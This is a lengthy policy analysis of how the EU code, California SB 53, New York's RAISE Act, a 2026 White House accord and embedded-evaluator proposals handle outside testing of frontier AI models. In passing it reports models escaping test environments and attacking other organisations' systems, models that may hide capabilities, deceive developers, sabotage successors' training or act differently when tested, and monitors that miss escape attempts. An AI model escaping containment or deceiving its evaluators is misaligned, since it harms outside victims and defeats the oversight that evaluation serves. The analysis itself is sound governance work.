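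An industry comment, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that requiring external testing would go beyond the law. It cited Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the AI Act that lets developers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. It added that qualified assessors were scarce and that nobody had yet developed standards for judging them. The last two points were fair, and the exception for failed searches for assessors addresses the shortage.

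The final text is close to what Soder and Oueslati proposed. Internal expertise no longer exempts a developer, and the 20-day public call matches their four weeks, but the code keeps the exception for similarly safe models. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused big technology companies of using structural advantages to weaken the code. That may be true of the code overall, but the companies lost on whether outside evaluation should be compulsory. They did better on access. By their account, the second draft required access to a model's internals, whereas the final code requires it only "as appropriate".

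### A release without outside evaluators

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model that no outsider has evaluated. On tests of biology, manipulation and loss of control, the model does no better than its predecessor, which went through the full risk assessment. But it solves 62% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with the predecessor's 48%.

For the first three risks, the developer can probably use the predecessor as a reference model, but it can't for cyberattacks, because a gain of 14 percentage points is hard to call minor. So it needs an outside evaluation of that risk, unless it searched early for evaluators and found none available. If it first contacted evaluators two weeks before launch and they were all busy, it didn't search early enough, and it has to postpone the launch or break the code.

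The table compares what a company would have to show under the code and under a promise of outside evaluation "as appropriate".

| What the developer must show | EU code | "As appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| For biology, manipulation and loss of control | A qualifying reference model, benchmark scores, and no new risk scenarios or worrying differences | That it judged outside evaluation inappropriate |
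| For cyberattacks | An early search, prompt notice to the evaluators it identified, and nobody qualified whom it could appoint | The same judgement |
| To whom | The AI Office, in writing | Nobody |
| What would prove it wrong | A higher benchmark score, a late search, or a qualified evaluator who was available | Hardly anything |

The AI Office might not receive the written explanation until after the model is public. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report at launch and the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. In the interim report, the developer must state whether outside evaluators informed the decision to release, but it can leave out its reasons for having none. The public may never read those reasons, because signatories have to publish a summary of a Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

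The reporting rule also has a gap. It requires a justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved". A developer that hired one evaluator for biology could argue that it didn't have to explain why it hadn't found a cyberattack specialist, although it would still have had to look for one.

### How a company might write it into its own framework

Signatories must also have a framework describing how they will follow the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer. METR released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it, but warned that it may not fully comply with the code.

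The summary of the August 2025 version says that outside assessment "may inform decisions", wording the company could not breach whatever it did. The November summary is much more specific: "We provide independent external evaluators with access to the most capable model versions". This access includes the models' reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards. The commitment applies to every systemic risk the company identifies, unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

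A company that adopted the November sentence would break its promise if it gave evaluators only the public version or left out one of the risks. The code defines the exception, so the company couldn't add a condition such as OpenAI's "if we deem". But the sentence is about monitoring after release and doesn't specify a number of days, so a company could satisfy it by giving evaluators the right version for one afternoon. Its pledge would also need to cover evaluation before release and say how long evaluators would have access.

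### Who decides what is "adequate"

The European Commission's code still leaves a lot to judgement. It uses "adequate" to describe the evaluators' qualifications, access, time and number, but the glossary doesn't define the word. The glossary does define "appropriate", as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Critics can use this definition to challenge a developer that withholds a model's reasoning. The developer has to argue that evaluators didn't need the reasoning to measure the risk, not just that sharing it would be inconvenient.

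One of the code's recitals says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which a developer could cite to justify a short test. Another says the code should be interpreted to serve the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours a longer one.

The developer settles such arguments itself under the company frameworks, but the Commission can overrule it under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it doesn't have to accept a developer's claim that a model is similarly safe.

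However, the Commission enforces the Act, and the code is only one way of complying with it. A signatory that skipped outside evaluation without a valid exception could argue that it had met its legal duties by other means. It would then rely on the Act's wording, including the "as appropriate" in Recital 114. Meta did not sign the code, so it would rely on that wording from the start. The Commission could reply that outside testing was appropriate for such a powerful model. Critics of the Seoul signatories could make the same argument, but unlike the Commission, they had no power to impose a fine.

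The AI Office was still working on standards for outside evaluators shortly before these powers began. On 12 June, the European Commission issued its *Call for participants* (2026), seeking experts for a workshop on the independence and qualifications evaluators should have. The workshop was provisionally scheduled for 15 July, eighteen days before enforcement started.

Enforcement also depends on the AI Office having enough staff to check what developers send it. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If that happens and the supply of evaluators doesn't keep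 up, more developers will search early and in good faith, find no evaluator, and release their models without outside evaluation while still complying with the code.

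## California and New York law: when a company's own wording becomes enforceable

The laws passed in California and New York only require a developer to disclose how far outsiders were involved in evaluating its models, while the EU code requires it to justify releasing an advanced model that no outsider has evaluated. But both states also require large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so if a framework promises outside testing, that promise becomes enforceable as written, including its qualifiers.

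California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, *S. 8828*, shares most of California's wording. Both laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

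### A duty to disclose, not a duty to test

California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A company that wrote "We decide case by case whether to use third parties" would have described its approach, and arguably so would one that wrote "We do not use third parties."

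New York law requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same subjects. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this duty identical to California's, but the words "in detail" should have some effect. That one sentence about deciding case by case would be hard to call detailed. Still, a company could explain at length how it decides whether to use outsiders without promising to use any.

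Both laws also require a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it is released. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though that extent can be zero. This requirement is firmer than the Seoul wording, "how, if at all", because it has a deadline and applies to every such release. If it had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not have waited a month to mention outside testers.

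Neither law requires a company to name its evaluators or disclose which version they tested, for how long, or with what access. The laws also don't define "third-party evaluator" or require evaluators to be independent. The statement "Outside experts took part in our biology evaluations" could therefore describe two days of work by a contractor or a month of work by an institute.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
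|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Framework's content on third parties | How the company "approaches" using them | "In detail", how the company "handles" using them |
| Report at release | Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
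| Who can sue for these penalties | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Earlier drafts of both states' laws were stricter. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, one version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped an audit requirement too.

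New York's bill also lost a clause that dealt directly with vague wording. As first introduced in the state Senate, the bill required a company's protocol to be specific enough for the company or a third party "to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The phrase "as appropriate" would probably have failed that test, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company did what it considered appropriate. The amended act calls for detail, but a company can describe a process in detail without committing to anything.

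### What a company can be penalised for

If a large developer doesn't comply with its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty even if the failure didn't harm or mislead anyone. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt from this prohibition.

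That exception doesn't cover the failure itself. Suppose a framework promises outside testers 20 working days with each model. They get only 15 because of an honest scheduling mistake, and the company reports that it kept its promise. The law may excuse the report, but the company has still failed to comply with its framework.

If a rival's framework promises outside testing "where appropriate", and the rival uses no third-party evaluators and truthfully reports this, the attorney general would have to show that testing was appropriate. If the clause said "where we consider it appropriate", even that wouldn't be enough. So the rival probably hasn't broken the law, though the company that gave testers 15 days has.

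A company's lawyers can foresee this when they draft the framework and advise the company to keep its 20 days as an internal target and publish a looser commitment. The looser wording protects the company if it misses the target and has no drawback otherwise.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken a promise after publishing it, as long as it publishes the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Nobody has to approve the change. Read literally, the 30-day rule might even let a company drop its promise of outside testing, launch a model the next day, and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company has to follow the framework on its website until it publishes a replacement.

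### Puffery and the case for staying vague

US law on deceptive statements gives companies a similar reason to be vague. Courts distinguish specific factual claims, which can be false, from puffery, meaning boasts so general that no reasonable person would rely on them. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute over turfgrass advertisements, the federal appeals court that covers California treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but "50% Less Mowing" as a measurable claim that a competitor could challenge in court.

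The same court took a similar approach to company policies in a securities case, *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard's chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code and resigned after an investigation found that he had violated it. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company's statements about the code had misled them. They lost because the court considered such a code "inherently aspirational" and not a claim that everyone at the company always obeyed it.

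By this reasoning, "We are committed to rigorous outside testing" is close to "Less is More", while "Two laboratories tested the release version for 20 days" is close to the claim about mowing. Neither case involved AI. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders, suing under securities law, had to show that the company had misled them, whereas under SB 53 California's attorney general can, without proving deception, penalise a company for not following its framework. Calling a clause aspirational is therefore not a complete defence. Vague wording still helps the company, because the attorney general has to identify something the clause required that the company didn't do.

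The main evidence that companies have responded to this incentive comes from a critic, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also tracked the Seoul signatories. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but did not submit its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which she describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She says this left Anthropic's detailed promises voluntary and its legally binding document "vague and discretionary".

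That is what one would expect if liability encourages hedging, but it is one company, and the timing doesn't establish the motive. Companies also hedged their promises of outside testing in 2023 and 2024, before either law existed. Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company like Anthropic, whose annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, so it also gives the company little reason to hedge. The company probably worries more about headlines saying it broke a safety law.

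The law can still apply to a detailed policy that is kept separate. SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic announced an outside review under its voluntary policy and the review never took place, it could be liable for the announcement. If it skipped the review and said nothing, the attorney general would have a harder case, but might argue that the voluntary policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which SB 53 defines broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

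### Can publicity do what the wording doesn't?

Defenders of these laws can answer that publication puts pressure on companies that use vague wording. A company must publish its framework for regulators, investors, journalists and competitors to read, and disclose at every launch how much outsiders did. If one company reports that three institutes tested its model and another reports none, customers and reporters can ask the second company why. Dean Ball, according to Gallagher, goes further and argues that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards.

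SB 53 also protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act and report it to the attorney general. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so a safety team member who knows that testers got 15 days instead of 20 can report it. According to MultiState, New York's final act has no such protection.

Publicity works best on gaps that outsiders can see. "No third-party evaluators were involved" would attract attention, but "external experts supported our assessment" might not, because readers can't tell how much the experts did. Similarly, a whistleblower can report that a company broke a definite promise, but not if the promise was so loosely worded that the company kept it.

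The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. The group quoted a report on AI policy commissioned by California's governor, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was needed. An early complaint under SB 53 showed how hard a less egregious case can be, even when the relevant documents are public.

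### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The complaint was about safeguards, but it depended on an ambiguous condition in OpenAI's framework, and a clause on outside testing could lead to the same kind of dispute.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. This account comes mainly from Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

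OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

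A model with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy needs the safeguards on either reading. The two readings give different results only for a model with high cyber risk and no long-range autonomy. OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, so whether the company had complied depended on the wording.

OpenAI's reading also left the company to judge whether its model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests, which its internal experts then confirmed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. So even someone who accepted OpenAI's interpretation would have had to trust its assessment of the model. Its clause on outside testing requires similar trust, because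 it applies "if we deem" deeper testing warranted.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the documents were unambiguous. He objected that OpenAI had neither admitted to missing its own requirement nor updated the framework before the release. An update would have been easy, because SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. If OpenAI had written "in conjunction with" into the document beforehand, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker complaint.

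The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty has become public. If the office did bring a case, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI from liability for saying it had complied, provided its reading was sincere and reasonable. OpenAI could still be liable for not complying if a court preferred the other reading.

The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had operated for days, and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, also reported a dispute over whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which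 OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought they had on a plain reading, but he conceded that the definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels", so OpenAI might argue that its models had not yet found the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer directly and said it was reviewing the incident.

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. None of the allegations is about outside testing. But the state chose a case where it could contrast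 assurances about monitoring and containment with a cyberattack that lasted about two and a half days. The case is closer to the "fairly egregious" one that Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted than to a dispute over the phrase "in conjunction with".

The complaint also shows how little an attorney general may be able to learn without an outside check. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

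### A proposal to audit the wording itself

New York is preparing to enforce its own law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would give such a unit more information by requiring every large developer to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, and where the framework needed "additional clarity and detail" for anyone to judge that.

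The verifier would see unredacted documents and publish a summary. It could not have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers.

This audit would check only compliance, so it still wouldn't oblige a company to let outsiders test a model. If a framework promised outside testing "as appropriate" and the company arranged none, the verifier might have to report that the company had complied. It could also report that the clause was too vague to check, and the attorney general could read that finding in full. But the bill doesn't require the company to rewrite the clause. Gallagher similarly thinks audits in general achieve little if the standards behind them lack substance. Her model is financial accounting, where an expert body under a federal regulator writes the rules that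 companies' auditors apply.

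## The 2026 White House accord: outside auditors without a definition of independence

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, although no law requires them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

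The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models now, although its title refers to "super intelligence." Trump uses that term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of the six companies except xAI had signed the White House's 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

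Mascellino sets out the four layers of checks that the companies agreed to:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems or getting into them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
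- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. US law and professional standards spell out what each of these involves, including what makes the accounting firm independent.

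### What an audit of controls can miss

Under the accord, an outsider assesses a company's controls, which might not involve testing a model. The choice between an auditor and an evaluator makes the requirement looser still, because an evaluator would normally run tests, but an auditor can do a respectable job by reading documents and interviewing staff.

A company might rely on a filter to block answers that would help someone make a pathogen, and it might have a choice of three reviewers. The first confirms that the filter is switched on and that an employee reads its alerts, but never sends the model a prompt. The second runs 200 dangerous prompts that the company supplies, and the filter blocks 196. The third spends a month writing its own prompts and finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter most of the time. Only the third finds that the control isn't working, but all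 three have assessed whether it is, so the company would satisfy the accord by hiring any of them.

Even that last reviewer hasn't measured how much help the model would give if the filter failed. A company that had wrongly concluded its model knew little about pathogens might not have installed a filter. The accord partly addresses this by including the monitoring of a model's capabilities among the controls the outsider has to assess. A demanding auditor would run a better test than the company's and compare the results, while a lenient one would confirm that the company ran its planned tests on schedule without checking whether they were any good.

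An audit of controls can also find problems that a test of a model would miss. Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An outside team that received a finished model shortly before launch could have studied it for weeks without learning that models could get out of the company's test environment. Someone examining the company's procedures would have had a better chance of finding this out.

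The accord's focus on controls is reasonable for some risks, but it becomes a problem if a company describes a review of its controls as outside testing of its models. California and New York require disclosures at each release but don't define "third-party evaluator", so a company could arguably count an auditor who never used the model as one in those disclosures.

### The accord against the six questions

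The table applies the six questions to the accord's promise of an outside auditor or evaluator. It draws on Mascellino and on *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune commentary by the head of a firm that performs security and AI assessments.

| Question | What the accord provides, on their accounts |
|---|---|
| Who tests | An independent external auditor or evaluator, with no definition of independence or of who qualifies |
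| Which version | No version, because the subject is the company's controls |
| When and for how long | The controls apply during training and deployment, but the audit has no stated date or length |
| With what access | No stated access to models, records or staff |
| Who decides whether the duty applies | No condition for the company to judge |
| What follows | Reports to an independent board committee, which ensures that the company fixes identified problems |

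The pledge has no condition attached, which is an advance on most earlier texts. A company that hires no outsider has broken its promise, whatever it thinks of its models' risks. The G7 code, the Seoul commitments and most company frameworks let a developer argue that outside testing wasn't called for.

The accord also avoids many of the old arguments about scope because it attaches the audit to the company and not to a particular release. OpenAI could decline to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it wasn't a frontier model, and Google could call Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Neither argument would excuse a signatory from having an auditor, since each signatory has other models and one set of controls may cover them all. (A company could still try to keep a particular model out of the auditor's scope.)

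The accord is also firmer than the 2023 commitments about what happens to the results. Under those commitments, a company could launch the day after receiving an alarming result from its testers. The accord requires someone to make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds, but a company can reduce the number it has to fix by narrowing what the auditor examines. Nor does the accord require the fixes to be made before release, at least by Mascellino's account.

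The accord is therefore weak mostly because it lets the company choose its auditor and set the terms of the audit.

### An auditor who designed the controls

Desai welcomed the accord but argued that it leaves "a critical gap", because it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and customers and regulators wouldn't know how much to trust either.

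In her main example, a firm accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the same firm helped design the controls, it is assessing its own work. If the scope left out major risks, customers may mistake a finding about a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system.

The accord defines neither independence nor what an audit must cover, and a definition of independence would fix only the first problem. A fully independent auditor can still agree to leave out biological risks and report accurately on everything else. Fixing the second problem would take a minimum scope, or at least a rule that every report must list what it left out.

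A definition based on money might not exclude the designer of a company's controls either. The EU code excludes evaluators who depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A large consultancy that earned 1% of its income from designing a company's controls wouldn't obviously depend on that company, but it would still be reluctant to report that its own design had failed. US accounting law deals with this conflict separately. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 generally forbids a firm that audits a listed company's accounts to design the financial information systems behind them, however small the fee.

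Since the accord does not define independence, a range of arrangements could qualify. The auditor might be a consultancy that hopes to sell the company other services, or a nonprofit whose donors own shares in it. Two signatories could even audit each other. As rivals, they would have some reason to look hard for faults, but they would also have some reason to be lenient, since each would be inspecting the other's controls. An evaluator who works inside the company, as Anthropic has begun to allow, could also qualify.

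Desai also considers how a company may respond to an unwelcome finding, such as a serious weakness in a model's security. It may dispute the finding or press the auditor to narrow the scope. She argues that the auditor must be free to stand by the evidence, because the company can't fix a problem properly if the report understates it. The accord lets the auditor report to the board committee, which should help. But it doesn't prevent managers from replacing an auditor who does so, and an auditor who wants the next contract may hesitate for that reason.

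Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' own work. She also wants reports to state their scope and limits. She thinks audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background, in her view, qualifies someone to assess everything. She cites as progress a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which combines an established type of security report with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter.

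According to Fortune's note on the article, Desai's firm, Schellman, sells the accredited assessments she writes about. This matters more for her proposals than for her criticism. Anyone can check a two-page document for a definition of independence, but rules that favoured accredited firms would bring work to Schellman and might shut out small research groups that are better at testing models. Her proposals also bring back some of the discretion she objects to, since she recommends accreditation "where appropriate" and wants expectations to "match the risks involved". These phrases are harmless in an article, but a standard that used them would need to specify who decides what is appropriate and who estimates the risk.

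### A "morally binding" promise and its defenders

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

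The lack of a definition makes the accord's promise easier to keep, and it also makes false claims about an audit harder to prove under other laws that could apply. If a large developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, and the auditor was its own subsidiary, California's attorney general would have a plausible case under Senate Bill 53's ban on false statements. The case would be much harder against a company whose auditor had also designed the controls, because the company could reply that the accord doesn't define independence and that its use of the word was reasonable.

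The administration defends the voluntary approach as deliberate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, JD Vance, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasised that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

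Several layers of review are better than one if they fail for different reasons. An outsider might spot a weakness that an internal team overlooks because its members built the system. The benefit shrinks if every layer relies on the same information. An auditor who sees only the documents that the internal team selected will probably repeat that team's mistakes, and the board committee will then receive two reports with the same errors.

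Zuckerberg's point about public confidence depends on what the public can see. The auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino's account of the four layers doesn't mention publication. A company could commission narrow audits of five controls, get good results on three and publish only those. Even if each published report were accurate, readers would have more confidence than the full results justified.

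The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more detached defence of the agreement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) saw it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and called it "in many ways a positive step", but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Speed is probably the best argument for self-regulation here. The six companies agreed to have auditors within about three months of signing, whereas the audits that California considered and then dropped would not have started until 2030. But companies that hire auditors this soon will be choosing from a small and inexperienced field, with no agreed standard for judging them.

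The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may still define independence. But the definition would then be written by the same companies the auditors examine. The US avoids this conflict in financial auditing by leaving the rules to an outside body. AI companies know more than anyone else about how their controls work, which is a good reason to consult them about test methods but a much weaker reason to let them decide how close an auditor may be to its client.

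According to Mascellino, the accord also allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but commits the companies to them regardless. The 2023 White House text went further, describing itself as a first step towards "binding obligations". Signatories in 2026 therefore have less reason than those in 2023 to expect that a regulator will eventually define "independent".

### Deadlines for hiring, but none for finishing

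The September accord had no dates, so a company without an auditor could say that it was still looking. In December, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable with them. Trump had announced the task force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House published the timetable on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

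The middle column below follows Stan's list of the commitments. SpaceX appears there as the signatory because it now owns xAI. The last column gives the least a company could do to comply.

| Deadline | Commitment | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give the job to a few existing employees |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a short review of one control |
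| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Adopt standards that its current controls already meet |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" convene an independent committee of directors, which would check whether the company is complying | Try to arrange a meeting |

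The deadline for hiring an auditor makes the promise much easier to check, because a company without an outside auditor under contract on 1 January has missed it. Watchdogs similarly used the Seoul commitments' deadline for safety frameworks to name the companies that had published nothing. But anyone could look for a framework on a company's website, whereas the timetable doesn't require a company to name its auditor. If a company keeps the name private, outsiders will have to take its word, or the White House's, that it has hired one.

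The words "aim to", which also soften Google DeepMind's framework, make the commitment about the board weaker than the one about the auditor. A company whose committee never met could still comply. This is odd, because a company has far more control over when its own directors meet than over whether a qualified auditor is available.

The timetable partly answers one of the six questions, about timing, by fixing when a company must hire its auditor. It also confirms the accord's answer to another, that no company can decide an audit isn't needed, since all six must hire an auditor. It still leaves open what access the auditor gets and which version of the model is audited. It doesn't define independence, and in Stan's list "independent" describes only the board committee. The list also mentions only an "auditor", where the accord allowed an auditor or an evaluator. This is probably shorthand,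 but a company that wanted only a review of its paperwork could cite it.

The timetable appeared on 3 December, which left companies 19 US working days to hire an auditor by the end of the month. The EU code suggests a public call of 20 working days just to find evaluators. The companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, so any that started looking then had time for a good search. A company that waited would be tempted to hire a firm it already used, and the accord has no rule on conflicts of interest to prevent this.

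A company must also hire its auditor by 31 December, a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls. An auditor who started work immediately would have to judge the controls against the company's existing criteria or bring its own. Starting early could help the auditor if the company let it comment on the draft standards. But an auditor who helped to write the standards would be checking controls against its own work, a milder version of the conflict that Desai describes.

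The standards are also "internal", so the company decides how well its controls must perform. Suppose it requires its monitoring system to catch at least 60% of a model's attempts to get out of a test environment. The auditor stages 100 attempts and the system catches 64. The system meets the company's standard, but the question under the accord is whether the controls are working, and it is hard to be satisfied with a system that misses 36 attempts in 100. The auditor's contract would probably determine which of these conclusions reached the board.

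The December timetable puts the board committee last, so a company can hire its AI auditor a month before the committee is due to meet. Unless the company already has a suitable committee, its managers will presumably choose the auditor. At a listed US company, the audit committee appoints the accounting firm so that managers don't choose the people who check their work.

If the committee does meet by 31 January, it may have little from the auditor to discuss. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 19 US working days before that date, while the EU code gives 20 as an example of a suitable period for evaluating a model. In that case, the directors would review compliance mostly from what the company's own staff told them.

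As Stan points out, the timetable also sets no date by which the auditor must finish. It has no dates for starting work, delivering a first report or repeating the audit either. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, spend the spring negotiating the scope, release two new models over the summer and still be waiting for the auditor's first findings at the end of 2027 without having missed a deadline.

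## Embedded evaluators: attempts to define independence and access

Under the White House accord, a company must hire an outside auditor but doesn't have to show the auditor anything in particular. Earlier in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees.

The case for embedding is that outsiders used to arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and Apollo thinks some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise in that period. For example, a model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures,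 such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. (It has an interest in the argument, since it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself.)

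### What the heads of the companies called for

In the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's pledge, under which every frontier company would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR". The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei added that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

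Anthropic's commitment is more specific than most of the promises made since 2023. It covers models during training, so keeping outside evaluators away until launch would break it. It has no end date and no condition that lets Anthropic decide evaluators aren't needed.

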